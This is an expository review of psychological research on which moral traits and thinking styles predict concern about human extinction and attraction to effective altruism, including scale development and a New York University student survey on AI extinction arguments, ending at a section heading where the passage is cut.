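# Psychological traits that predict concern about existential risk and effective altruist commitment

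## What the studies try to predict, and the traits they measure

Psychologists have studied which moral attitudes and thinking styles correlate with concern about human extinction, and which correlate with joining effective altruism, a movement and philosophy that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources. The findings matter for recruitment. If a fellowship on AI risk picks applicants who are altruistic, reflective and utilitarian-minded, it may also pick people who think an AI catastrophe is more likely than others do, even if the application never mentions AI. Agreement among the fellows would then partly reflect how the fellowship chose them, and would be weaker evidence about the risk.

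In *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, Schubert and Caviola (2024) suggest that outreach may do well to start with the few people who combine expansive altruism (willingness to help others, including distant ones) with effectiveness-focus (willingness to choose whatever helps most). Direct selection means choosing people by the belief itself, for example by admitting only applicants who already expect an AI catastrophe. Indirect selection means choosing people by one characteristic and thereby shifting the group's average on another that is correlated with it. The size of the shift depends on how strong the correlation is and how strict the selection is.

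An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or permanent destruction of humanity's potential, but most of the psychological studies ask only about extinction. Effective altruism emerged around 2010, and its members tend to work on global poverty and health, animal welfare, and extinction risks. Some members hold longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future is a key moral priority. In *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism*, Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021) explain how concern for future people leads to concern about extinction: future people may far outnumber the living, so even a 1% chance of preventing extinction could save a vast number of lives.

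### Three outcomes

Concern about existential risk can mean at least three things. The first is a priority judgment, which is how bad a person thinks extinction would be or how important they think it is to prevent. The second is a catastrophe estimate, which is the probability they give to extinction or a comparable disaster, from AI or from any cause. The third is commitment, which is what they do about the risk, such as donating, changing careers or joining a group.

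Suppose a nurse, Ana, thinks extinction would be the worst thing that could ever happen and wants governments to spend far more on preventing it, but puts the chance that AI will cause it this century at one in a thousand. She scores high on priority and low on estimated risk. These answers are consistent, because a small chance of an enormous loss can still deserve a lot of attention. Ana also gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities, which makes her a committed effective altruist by one common standard. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) reports that many in the movement have pledged at least 10% of their income to cost-effective charities. But none of Ana's donations go towards preventing extinction, so a study has to specify which commitment it counts.

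How likely people think extinction is should be measured separately from how much priority they give to preventing it, because neither can be worked out from the other. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants saw preventing extinction as a priority for society that deserved much greater resources, and the median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%.

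The distinction also affects which judgments a trait should predict. People who weigh everyone's welfare equally have an obvious reason to think extinction would be very bad, since it would affect so many, but this value gives them no reason to think extinction is likely. If they nevertheless give higher estimates of its probability, something else must explain the link, perhaps the books they read or the people they spend time with.

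### How to read the effect sizes

Most findings in this field are reported using three statistics. One is the correlation, written *r*, which measures how closely two scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one score falls in step as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both rise in step). A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. With a correlation of .20, people who are one standard deviation above average on a trait will on average be 0.2 standard deviations above average on the outcome. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 people in the top half on the trait are also in the top half on the outcome, compared with 50 if there were no correlation. The number is about 53 at a correlation of .10 and about 60 at .30.

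A standardized mean difference is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Kahane and colleagues measured support for impartially promoting everyone's welfare on a seven-point scale. Democrats averaged 3.77 and Republicans 3.32, with a standard deviation of 1.22 in each group, so the standardized difference is 0.45 divided by 1.22, or about 0.37. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen Democrat would outscore a randomly chosen Republican about 60% of the time. *Effect Sizes and Artifacts* explains that correlations and standardized mean differences don't depend on the original questionnaire's units, so they can be compared across studies that used different questionnaires.

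Researchers use an odds ratio when the outcome is a yes or a no, such as joining a group. The odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who do not. If 20 of 100 high scorers join, their odds are 20/80, or 0.25. If 10 of 100 low scorers join, their odds are 10/90, or about 0.11. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. An odds ratio of 1 means the two groups have the same odds. In this example, high scorers are only twice as likely to join (20% versus 10%), and the gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of chances widens as the outcome becomes more common. When a study reports an odds ratio for each step up a scale, its meaning also depends on the size of the step.

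Psychologists long followed the statistician Jacob Cohen in calling correlations of .10, .30 and .50 small, medium and large, thresholds he based mostly on his impressions. *Effect size guidelines for individual differences researchers* checks them against 708 correlations, each pooled from many studies. A quarter were below .11, half were below .19 and three quarters were below .29, and fewer than 3% reached .50. The paper recommends treating .10, .20 and .30 as relatively small, typical and relatively large. *Correlational effect size benchmarks*, which covers 147,328 correlations from two applied psychology journals, also concludes that Cohen's thresholds are too high. These labels only rank a result against other results in psychology. A relatively large correlation of .30 still accounts for just 9% of the variation in the outcome (the square of .30).

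When a survey measures everything in one sitting, a correlation between two measures does not show whether one causes the other or something else causes both. Suppose people who care impartially about everyone also give higher probabilities of AI catastrophe. Their values may have led them to read about extinction, or they may have joined effective altruism for other reasons and picked up both the values and the estimates there. Education or age could also influence both.

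The cause of the correlation matters less to a recruiter if the correlation already exists among applicants, because choosing on the trait will then shift the estimates regardless. But if membership of the movement produces the correlation, choosing newcomers on the trait may not shift the estimates at first.

### Moral traits

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that brings about the most well-being overall, counting everyone equally. Hardly anyone outside philosophy holds it in full, but people lean towards it to different degrees, which the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures. Kahane and colleagues began with 94 statements and had 11 moral philosophers review them, including supporters and opponents of utilitarianism. They then tested a revised set of 77 on 960 people recruited online. The final scale has nine statements in two groups. Respondents rate each statement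 from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and their ratings are averaged to give a score for each group.

Five statements measure impartial beneficence, which is support for making personal sacrifices to promote everyone's welfare equally. One is that we should feel morally obliged to give a kidney to someone with kidney failure. The other four measure instrumental harm, which is acceptance of harming some people to benefit a larger number. A typical one is that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to get information that stops a bomb from killing hundreds.

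A philosopher can derive both attitudes from one principle, yet in the general public they are nearly unrelated. The correlation between them was .04 among the 960 people and .14 in a new sample of 282. That second sample also answered other questionnaires, and the two halves of the scale went with quite different people:

| Correlation with | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
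| Empathic concern | .33 | −.16 |
| Identification with all of humanity | .33 | −.19 |
| Psychopathic traits | .09 | .30 |
| Share of an imagined $100 bonus given to charity | .40 | .03 |
| Wanting to protect the environment for future humans | .14 | −.21 |

The charity result is large by the standards of the field, though no real money was given. The environmental question comes closest to concern about humanity's future, and its link with impartial beneficence is fairly weak. "Utilitarian-minded" is a poor description of an applicant because it covers both willingness to give up a kidney and willingness to condone torture, which belong to different halves of the scale. A programme that wants people with the first trait could select people with the second if it used the wrong half.

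Among 81 experts in moral philosophy, about half graduate students, the correlation between the two halves was .75. Learning the theory may have led people who held one attitude to adopt the other, or people who already held both may have been drawn to the subject. The sampling probably also raised the correlation, as recruiting from both extremes tends to do. Kahane and colleagues deliberately approached groups that lean utilitarian, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, and groups that lean the other way, such as the conservative Anscombe Bioethics Centre. Whatever the cause, a correlation measured in the general public may not hold inside a movement whose members have read the philosophy.

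Moral expansiveness is the breadth of a person's moral concern. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, measure it by asking people to sort 30 entities into four zones: an inner circle for those they owe the most, an outer circle, the fringes of moral concern, and outside moral concern. Each placement earns 3, 2, 1 or 0 points, so totals run from 0 to 90. In a first sample of 117 Americans, the average was 44. Family and friends scored highest and villains lowest, below plants.

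The total combines how many entities a person cares about with how much they care about each. Someone who puts 15 entities in the inner circle and excludes the other 15 scores 45, and so does someone who splits all 30 evenly between the outer circle and the fringes. The entities fall into ten categories, from relatives and strangers to animals and the natural environment, but none covers people not yet born. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee concern for future generations, the part of moral concern that matters most to longtermists.

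### Thinking styles

The need for cognition is how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. People rate how well statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" describe them. In *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition*, Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and Wolf (2018) recount that the psychologists who devised the questionnaire kept the statements that best separated university teachers from assembly-line workers. This may help explain why scores on the three researchers' six-item version correlated .30 with education among 299 British adults. Kahane and colleagues found practically no relation in the public between the need for cognition and either half of the Oxford scale, which measures utilitarian leanings (.06 and −.03).

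Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check and override a wrong first answer. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, introduced a test of it with three short problems. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and test-takers must work out the price of the ball. Most people immediately think of 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

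Solving the problem also takes some arithmetic, and Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, tried to separate reflection from numerical skill. They counted any answer other than the tempting one as a sign of reflection, and the share of those answers that were correct as a sign of numerical skill. Across two studies, the first with 1,413 Americans, numerical skill explained why the test predicted good decisions, and reflection added nothing. This complicates research on catastrophe estimates, which are themselves numbers. If high scorers on the test give different probabilities of extinction, they may be more comfortable with very small percentages rather than more reflective.

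Actively open-minded thinking is a self-reported readiness to look for and weigh evidence against one's own views. UBC Sauder's *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)* reproduces an 11-statement version of the scale, which includes "People should search actively for reasons why they might be wrong." According to the same page, the scale measures what people believe about good thinking, not how they think. Stanovich and Toplak (2023) give evidence for this distinction in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*. They report that high scorers do better on many reasoning tasks and are less superstitious, but are no better at avoiding "myside" thinking, the habit of favouring evidence for one's own side. High-scoring recruits could therefore still be lenient towards arguments that AI is dangerous, or that it is safe, depending on what they already believed.

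The wording is also a problem, because several statements ask whether people should revise their "beliefs" in the light of evidence. Stanovich and Toplak argue that religious respondents take this to mean their faith, while secular ones think of something easier to give up. Short versions with many such statements correlate with religiosity at about −.5 to −.7, compared with −.25 to −.40 for the longer versions that Stanovich and Toplak's group used. A programme that screened applicants with one of the short versions would considerably favour secular people. Impartial beneficence has a slight positive correlation with religiosity (.15 in Kahane and colleagues' data).

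Open-mindedness, the need for cognition and skill at trick problems can all be called "reflective", and researchers quite often add them into one score. In *Types of Analytic Thinkers* (2026), Svedholm-Häkkinen examined how they combine in samples of 339, 400 and 2,484 people. One type of analytic thinker scored high on all three, another scored high on open-mindedness and the need for cognition but not on the trick problems, and a further type showed the reverse. People who were good only at the trick problems did not show the resistance to misinformation and conspiracy theories that psychologists usually expect of analytic thinkers.

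## Two scales for who finds effective altruism appealing

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale and the tests of thinking style measure general tendencies that may or may not lead someone to effective altruism. Schubert and Caviola wanted a questionnaire to identify people who like the movement's ideas as soon as they hear them. With David Althaus and Joshua Lewis, they ran ten studies and developed two short scales, one for expansive altruism and one for effectiveness-focus.

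Caviola had helped to write the *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2018), but he and his colleagues thought it too extreme for measuring who finds effective altruism appealing. In its section on impartial beneficence, people are asked whether they must sacrifice a leg if nothing else will save another person's life, and whether they should stop favouring those close to them. An effective altruist can answer no to both. For most purposes, it is enough to give away 10% of one's income or choose a high-impact career one enjoys, and to take distant strangers into account while still putting family first.

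The instrumental harm half has a different problem. Respondents say, for instance, whether a government should use political oppression for a short time if nothing else will secure the people's well-being. Effective altruism doesn't require anyone to accept that, but it does require people to put their money where it helps most and leave someone else without help, which many find uncomfortable.

### From 100 statements to 12

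The researchers wrote more than 100 short statements about helping others. They dropped the ones that did not predict three outcomes: agreement with the main principles of effective altruism, interest in learning more about it, and willingness to change careers to do more good.

Next they collected more answers from Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and ran a factor analysis. This method uses the correlations between statements to find groups of statements whose answers vary together. If people who agree with one statement in a group usually agree with the others, a single underlying attitude may explain all their answers. The researchers hadn't predicted how many groups there would be, and a two-group solution was the most stable.

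One group combined generosity with breadth of concern. In principle these are separate, since a person could care equally about everyone on earth and still give nothing away. In practice, people who were willing to make sacrifices also tended to care about distant strangers, future generations and animals. The six statements that make up the expansive altruism scale cover:

- using a significant amount of one's own time or money to improve the world, once one's family has the basics
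- making significant sacrifices for needy strangers one will never meet
- people in wealthy countries giving away a substantial share of their income
- changing career if that would improve the lives of people in need
- putting a lot of emphasis on the well-being of people thousands of years from now
- treating suffering as roughly equally important in every species

The effectiveness-focus scale begins with a scenario. Respondents imagine that they have limited time or money for doing good, that the stakes are high, and that all the available options do some good. They then rate six claims:

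- helping one person is less valuable than helping two people equally
- the most important consideration is how much good each unit of resources does
- evidence and reason should decide, even when one's emotions favour another option
- it is right to leave one person without help if that makes it possible to help more people
- a large group should usually come before a small one, even if that seems unfair
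- it is wrong to do some good when an alternative would do much more

The statements are uncomfortable on purpose. Most people support effectiveness in the abstract, so nearly everyone would have agreed with milder statements, and the researchers would have learned little about how people differ.

As on the Oxford scale, respondents rate every statement from 1 to 7, and their score on each scale is the average of six ratings. The researchers checked whether the six statements belong together using Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency that depends on the number of statements and how strongly they correlate. For six statements with an average correlation of *r*, alpha is roughly 6*r* / (1 + 5*r*). Alpha was .80 for one scale and .83 for the other, which implies average correlations of about .40 and .45, so the statements on each scale overlap considerably but are not identical.

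All 12 items are worded so that agreement raises the score. People who tend to agree with any survey statement will therefore score high on both scales, whatever their views. The researchers acknowledge that this may have raised the averages. It could also have created some of the correlation between the scales.

### What the scales predicted among Americans

The US surveys covered 534 people. Scores on both scales averaged 4.4, slightly above the neutral midpoint of 4, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The scales correlated at .23, so many people scored high on one and not on the other. Only 14% of people reached 5 on both scales, and only 3% reached 6 on both. Given the averages and standard deviations, about 29% should reach 5 on each scale, and the same share would reach 5 on both if the scales measured the same thing.

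In one of the surveys, 259 people also read a short summary of effective altruism, said what they thought of it and completed several other questionnaires:

| Correlation with | Expansive altruism | Effectiveness-focus |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with effective altruism | .32 | .49 |
| Interest in learning more | .47 | .21 |
| Openness to career change | .49 | .19 |
| Would consider donating 10% of income | .42 | .07 |
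| Interest in a newsletter | .30 | .11 |
| Interest in reading a book | .17 | .11 |
| Impartial beneficence | .62 | .34 |
| Instrumental harm | .02 | .34 |
| Empathic concern | .48 | .00 |

Chance alone can easily produce a correlation of .10 in a sample of this size. The researchers tested many correlations without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they warn against reading much into the small ones.

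Agreement with the ideas was associated mainly with effectiveness-focus, while willingness to act on them was associated mainly with expansive altruism. The correlations imply that effectiveness-focus alone accounts for about 24% of the variation in agreement, and adding expansive altruism raises this to about 29%. Expansive altruism alone accounts for about 24% of the variation in openness to career change, and adding effectiveness-focus raises this to only 25%. If survey answers are a guide to what people do, a recruiter looking for people willing to change career would learn little more by also measuring effectiveness-focus.

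The researchers conclude that a person needs both traits to find effective altruism appealing straight away. The correlations don't establish this, because a very high score on one scale might make up for a middling score on the other. People who scored at least 5 on both scales agreed more with effective altruism than the full sample did (5.8 versus 4.8 out of 7), and more of them were open to changing career (78% versus 48%). But a test of whether both traits are necessary would compare these people with those who score very high on just one.

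The two scales differ more clearly in the charity tasks. In one task, participants said how they would divide a sum of money between themselves, their favourite charity and a highly effective charity for the world's poorest people. Expansive altruism predicted how much they gave away (.34), but effectiveness-focus hardly did (.09). Both predicted how much of the donated money went to the effective charity rather than the favourite (.29 and .26).

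In seven other tasks, participants chose between a more effective option and something people often prefer, such as helping a single identifiable victim, treating groups equally, or splitting a donation between charities. Effectiveness-focus predicted the more effective choice in all seven, with correlations from .16 to .40. Expansive altruism had almost no relationship with these choices, with correlations between −.08 and .08.

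Expansive altruism and impartial beneficence are very strongly correlated for this field. The new scale is milder than the Oxford one, but it seems to rank people in much the same order, perhaps partly because the two scales overlap in content. One Oxford statement is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when effective causes could use it, which is close to effective altruism.

The correlation of .34 between effectiveness-focus and instrumental harm is relatively large for research on individual differences, though the researchers call it weak. About 61 of every 100 people in the top half on effectiveness-focus would also be in the top half on instrumental harm. The two are still psychologically different, as the researchers conclude. Effectiveness-focused people were also more willing to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others (.31). A programme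 that selects on effectiveness-focus would therefore probably admit somewhat more people who accept harming a few to benefit many, even though none of the six statements mentions active harm.

Empathic concern is how much sympathy people report for others who are suffering. The psychologist Paul Bloom contrasts empathy with "rational compassion", a more detached concern that can extend to distant people. The researchers see expansive altruism as an example of rational compassion, but in their data, people with more expansive altruism also reported more empathic concern. Effectiveness-focus was unrelated to empathic concern, which counts against the idea that effectiveness-minded people are cold.

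### Who scores high on both

Left-wing people scored higher on both scales, with correlations of .33 for expansive altruism and .16 for effectiveness-focus. Younger people also scored higher on both (.16 and .12). Women scored slightly higher on expansive altruism (.12), and men scored higher on effectiveness-focus (.21). Religious people scored a little lower on effectiveness-focus (−.16).

These correlations are modest, but selecting people who score high on both scales still changes the makeup of a group noticeably. Women made up 46% of the full US sample and 27% of the 75 people who scored at least 5 on both. None of the 12 statements mentions gender, so the selection on gender is indirect. The selected group was also about four years younger on average and somewhat more left-wing. Estimates of AI risk could shift in the same way if they correlate with either scale, but the reported outcomes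 do not include the probability of any catastrophe.

More educated people scored slightly lower on expansive altruism (−.18), which is surprising because the movement has many graduates. Most of the difference came from the statements about changing career and about the suffering of other species. Educated people may have more invested in their current careers, though that would not explain their answers about animals. The researchers suspect the result may be specific to Mechanical Turk workers. They also note that people can share the movement's values without becoming heavily involved, and that education might matter only for involvement.

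### Students and committed members

The researchers also surveyed 96 undergraduates recruited through New York University's business school, about six in ten of whom studied business or economics. Most (69%) had never heard of effective altruism. The rest had at least "kind of" heard of it, but almost none of them seemed to know what it was when they tried to explain it. The students are therefore very unlikely to have learned their answers from the movement.

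The 96 students averaged 4.1 on expansive altruism, significantly lower than the online sample, and 4.3 on effectiveness-focus. Only 6% scored at least 5 on both. The scales still predicted agreement with effective altruism, with correlations of .46 for expansive altruism and .35 for effectiveness-focus, and interest in learning more, with correlations of .41 and .20. These numbers are uncertain because the sample is small. The correlation of .46, for example, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .29 to .60.

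The students also completed a measure of actively open-minded thinking, which correlated .24 with effectiveness-focus and .05 with expansive altruism. It was only weakly related to most of their reactions to effective altruism. It correlated .10 with agreement, and its only clear correlation was with openness to career change (.30). The researchers suggest that open-mindedness may matter later, when members have to decide which causes to prioritize. If so, recruiters who screen newcomers for open-mindedness are not selecting for initial enthusiasm.

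The third group was 226 effective altruists whom the researchers found through social media. They averaged 5.6 on expansive altruism and 6.0 on effectiveness-focus, about 1.2 and 1.7 standard deviations above the US sample. A randomly chosen member of this group would outscore a randomly chosen American about 80% of the time on expansive altruism and about 88% on effectiveness-focus. Within the group, those who identified more strongly with the movement tended to score higher on both scales (correlations of .37 and .35).

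| Share scoring at least | US online sample (534) | Business-school students (96) | Effective altruists (226) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 on both scales | 49% | 39% | 95% |
| 5 on both scales | 14% | 6% | 81% |
| 6 on both scales | 3% | 2% | 33% |

The scales are much more useful for describing effective altruists than for finding them, because effective altruists are so rare. Suppose that one person in 1,000 is an effective altruist. If 81% of effective altruists and 14% of other people reach 5 on both scales, then a group of 100,000 would include 81 effective altruists and about 14,000 other people who score that high. Someone who scores that high is far more likely than average to be an effective altruist, but the chance is still under 1%.

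Althaus accepts a version of this point. He considers 14% a fair estimate of how many Americans score 5 or more on both scales. He thinks the students' 6% is closer to the share who would find the ideas appealing and become highly engaged, though probably still too high. Agreeing that one would change career is much easier than doing it, and he expects deep involvement to also require other qualities, such as conscientiousness and high cognitive ability.

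### Statements chosen because they predict

The researchers kept statements that predicted interest in effective altruism, then reported that the finished scales predict it too. Selecting statements this way can inflate the correlations, because some statements may have predicted interest by chance and others may overlap with it in meaning.

If 250 people rated 100 statements that had nothing to do with effective altruism, the 12 that best predicted interest in it would still show correlations of about .10 on average, by luck alone. These correlations would vanish in a new sample. The researchers partly guarded against this by collecting more data after the screening, and the scales also worked among the business-school students. But Schubert and Caviola describe a later survey of 938 students in which some of the correlations were weaker. Expansive altruism's correlation with interest in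 learning more, for example, was .30 instead of .47. Luck need not be the whole explanation, because students also differ from the general public.

Testing the scales on new samples doesn't remove the overlap in meaning between their statements and the outcomes they predict. One expansive altruism statement is about changing career to help people in need, and openness to career change is also one of the outcomes. Another is about giving away a substantial share of income, which is close to the question about donating 10%. These two outcomes correlate with the scale at .49 and .42. The correlations are only .30 and .17 for the newsletter and book outcomes, which the statements don't mention, even though all four questions had yes-or-no answers. Similarly, effectiveness-focus best predicted responses on the task that asked how wrong it is to donate ineffectively (.40), and one of its six statements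 expresses nearly the same judgment.

Overlap can't explain everything. None of the 12 statements is about learning, yet expansive altruism correlated .47 with interest in learning more.

The researchers defend their choice of statements by saying they wanted to predict interest in effective altruism, not to define it. They kept some statements about what it would be "wrong" to do because these predicted interest well, although they don't think the movement has to see effective giving as a duty. This approach is reasonable if the only goal is prediction. It becomes a problem when someone cites the correlations as evidence that a separate trait explains why people like effective altruism, because the scales may partly measure how much people like the movement's ideas. Schubert and Caviola do not mention the screening step in their chapter on the scales, so readers of the book cannot see this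 problem.

The 259 Americans also took the Oxford scale, which was not chosen to predict interest in effective altruism. Researchers could therefore check whether its measure of impartial beneficence predicts that interest about as well as expansive altruism does. If it predicts much less well, either the new scale captures something the Oxford scale misses, or the new scale's statements predict well because of the screening. Testing another sample on outcomes that don't resemble any of the statements could then help distinguish these explanations.

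### Before or after joining

Members might score high because of what they learned in the movement. Someone could join because a friend did, spend a year reading about cost-effectiveness, and come to agree that helping one person is less valuable than helping two. The researchers think scores measured before people joined would probably still be related to joining, but they agree that taking part plausibly raises scores. They find this especially plausible for effectiveness-focus.

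Some informal data fit that view. EA Netherlands, a national group, added the statements to the application form for its introductory fellowship, and 110 people applied. They averaged 5.6 on expansive altruism, the same as the committed members, but 5.2 on effectiveness-focus, compared with the members' 6.0. Perhaps generous people with wide sympathies apply, and the movement then teaches them to focus on effectiveness. Less effectiveness-focused applicants may also drift away, which would raise the average among those who remain without changing anyone's mind. Applicants who want a place also have a reason to sound altruistic.

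Following the same newcomers for a year would distinguish learning from dropping out, and the researchers agree that such a study would be informative. If effectiveness-focus is mostly learned, recruiters who screen for it at the start would turn away people who could have acquired it.

An interest in extinction doesn't seem to require high scores. A teaching assistant gave the scales to 27 first-year students in a Stanford course called "Preventing Human Extinction". The students averaged 4.2 and 4.3 on the two scales, about the same as the public, and only one scored above 5 on both. The sample is small, and some students may have chosen the course because it fit their timetable.

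### Faking, and what people actually do

Fellowship applicants can see which answers would help them, and the researchers say the scales are too easy to game for use in competitive applications. They think performance-based tests would probably work better. They also say the expansive altruism scale may give higher scores to people who deceive themselves and lower scores to people who are humble. For example, a scrupulous applicant who doubts whether she would make "significant sacrifices" for strangers will score below one who has never thought about it. The researchers still think the scales could be useful as a short screening tool in some settings.

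Even honest answers may not match behaviour. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had donated an organ to a stranger scored below the public on effectiveness-focus, yet chose effective charities more often. The study's 119 effective altruists did outscore 176 members of the public on both scales, which supports the scales. This comparison is useful because a largely different team made it with a new sample, though it also measured effective altruists after they had joined the movement.

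In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) analysed the same participants and found that impartial beneficence predicted scores on both scales, among both the effective altruists and the public. This fits the original US results. But impartial beneficence did not predict which charities the effective altruists chose in 16 decisions, one of which determined where a real dollar went. People might choose more carefully with their own savings than with a dollar.

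The scales have therefore had some independent use, but little has been published about how they were developed. Schubert and Caviola cite an online write-up and data files for the original studies, not a journal article.

### The statement about future people

The statement about people thousands of years from now calls for a lot of emphasis on their well-being "even relative to the well-being of people who live today", which is close to longtermism. Because the score is an average of six ratings, two people who differ only on this statement, one answering 1 and the other 7, will score a full point apart, almost one standard deviation in the US sample.

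This makes it harder to use the scale to explain concern about extinction. If expansive altruists give preventing extinction a higher priority, the reason may be their generosity, or it may be that the scale already includes concern for the far future. The same problem affects comparisons within the movement, where longtermists scored higher than members focused on global poverty. The researchers respond that answers about poverty, future people and animals belong in one scale because they all correlated positively. They concede that the scale may be too broad to identify likely longtermists in particular.

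Researchers who want to predict priority judgments could leave this statement out and average the other five. If the correlation with concern about extinction barely changed, general altruism would be the better explanation.

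## A survey of 938 students on effective altruism, extinction and AI

In April 2022, the researchers who built the two scales gave them to students across New York University and also asked the students to rate how plausible they found the argument that AI could cause human extinction. This is the closest any study has come to directly testing whether people who are drawn to effective altruism also take AI risk more seriously, because most of the students were new to both subjects. But the researchers did not ask the students to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

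### Recruitment and order of questions

The researchers advertised a "Student Values Survey" by email and on social media, without mentioning effective altruism, and paid each student $20. Students could earn more by referring others. In two days, 1,045 people took part. The researchers dropped 107 who failed an attention check or finished in under seven minutes (the median time was about 19 minutes), which left 938. The average age was 22.5, about half were undergraduates, and the ratio of men to women was close to the university's. Computing students were somewhat overrepresented and arts students were underrepresented.

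Two thirds of the sample came through another student's referral link. Friends tend to share opinions, so margins of error that assume independent answers are too narrow. About 13% had also heard of the survey from someone they believed to be an effective altruist. These students did not agree with effective altruism significantly more than the others did.

The survey began by asking whether students had heard of effective altruism. About 41% said yes, but many of them could not explain it. The researchers judged from the written explanations that 7.4% clearly knew what it was, 10.6% possibly did and 82.1% did not. *How many people have heard of effective altruism* used similar measures and reports a broadly similar estimate for the same population. A quarter of the students said they had heard of existential risk mitigation, but that figure is probably too high for the same reason.

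Later in the survey, the students read three texts and answered questions after each:

- A one-page introduction to effective altruism. Its principles were to help as many individuals as possible, to count everybody roughly the same, including people in the future and animals, and to use reason and evidence. Students rated how much they agreed.
- A short case for reducing existential risk. Students read that some people put the total risk this century at one in six, that the most severe risks are human-caused, and that reducing them may be a key moral priority. They rated their agreement with the argument, and with the claim that this is one of the most important global problems.
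- A brief argument about AI. Students read that some experts consider uncontrolled AI the biggest extinction risk and think it could happen this century, so that making AI safe might be one of the most important global problems. They rated how plausible this was.

The students then estimated the chance of human extinction. The researchers do not report when students completed the two trait scales. If they did so after reading the introduction, the text may have influenced their scores.

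All three texts argued for one side. The researchers suggest that future surveys also include criticism, which would help distinguish people who still agree after reading objections from those who agree with whatever they read.

### Sympathy for effective altruism and the AI argument

On scales from 1 to 7, the students averaged 4.8 for agreement with effective altruism, 4.6 for agreement with the existential risk argument and 3.9 for the plausibility of the AI argument, just below the midpoint. Responses varied widely, and about one student in ten gave the AI argument a 7.

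| Correlation with | Existential risk argument | Existential risk as a top global problem | AI argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansive altruism | .28 | positive, no figure | no figure |
| Effectiveness-focus | .17 | positive, no figure | no figure |
| Agreement with effective altruism | .35 | .28 | .15 |
| Being among the most sympathetic students | .20 | .16 | .08 |
| SAT score | none | no figure | −.13 |
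| Religiosity | no figure | .09 | .15 |

Expansive altruism predicted agreement with the existential risk argument better than effectiveness-focus did. Part of this difference may arise because the expansive altruism scale includes a statement about people thousands of years from now.

The researchers do not report how either trait correlated with the AI argument, which is the figure a recruiter for an AI programme would most want. Every correlation they do report is statistically significant, so they may have left these two out because they were too small to be significant, or to save space.

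Agreement with effective altruism is the nearest substitute. It correlates less than half as strongly with the AI argument (.15) as with the existential risk argument (.35), and with this many students the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Of every 100 students in the top half for agreement with effective altruism, about 61 would also be in the top half for the existential risk argument, but only about 55 for the AI argument.

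Values may explain most of the difference. The introduction to effective altruism given to students included the claims that trillions of people could live in the future and that these people matter too. Someone who accepts those claims already accepts most of the case for seeing extinction as a terrible loss. Accepting the AI argument also requires a belief about technology.

Even the .15 correlation may overstate how much sympathetic students believe in the danger. The AI argument ended with a claim about priorities, so a student who doubted that AI would ever cause extinction could still find it plausible that a small risk deserves serious attention. Students who tend to agree with any survey question would also raise the correlation. Religiosity had the same correlation (.15) with finding the AI argument plausible, though it is not considered a trait of effective altruists. However, the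 most common answer on religiosity was none at all.

Students who already knew about effective altruism were no more persuaded by the existential risk and AI arguments than the rest, and they did not score higher on the two trait scales. So the correlations in this sample probably do not come from the movement's teaching. But only about 70 students clearly knew what effective altruism was, and only eight described the university's effective altruism group or fellowship in a way that showed they had taken part, so the survey can't show how membership affects people's views.

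The researchers also picked out the 83 students (8.8%) who scored at least 5 on each of expansive altruism, effectiveness-focus, agreement with effective altruism and interest in learning more about it. Only 14.5% of them clearly knew what effective altruism was. They were more left-wing than the other students (a correlation of .12), but similar in age and SAT scores.

The correlations for this group understate how much it differs from other students, because a correlation with membership of a small group is low even when the group differs a good deal from everyone else. For the AI argument, the correlation of .08 corresponds to a gap of about 0.28 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen member of the group would find the argument more plausible than a randomly chosen other student about 58% of the time. For the existential risk argument, the gap is about 0.72 standard deviations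 and the figure is about 69%.

None of the four criteria is about AI, yet the students who met them found the AI argument somewhat more plausible, which is indirect selection on a small scale. The size of the effect is very uncertain, since the data are compatible with a gap of about 0.05 to 0.5 standard deviations. If the true correlation were zero, a correlation of .08 or stronger in either direction would still occur by chance in about one test in 70. The researchers ran many tests without stating hypotheses in advance, and they expect some of their weak results to be false positives. The correlation of .15 is less likely to be a false positive.

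The survey covers one university and predates the release of ChatGPT by seven months. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) found more agreement among students who had taken a computer science class on AI. At New York University, computing students agreed slightly more with the existential risk argument (.07), but no field of study was reliably linked to how plausible students found the AI argument. The results may differ because the universities do, or because two years of progress in AI changed how students with some technical knowledge see the risk. The Harvard students also answered a different question, about whether reducing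 the risk should be a priority.

### SAT scores and expected-value choices

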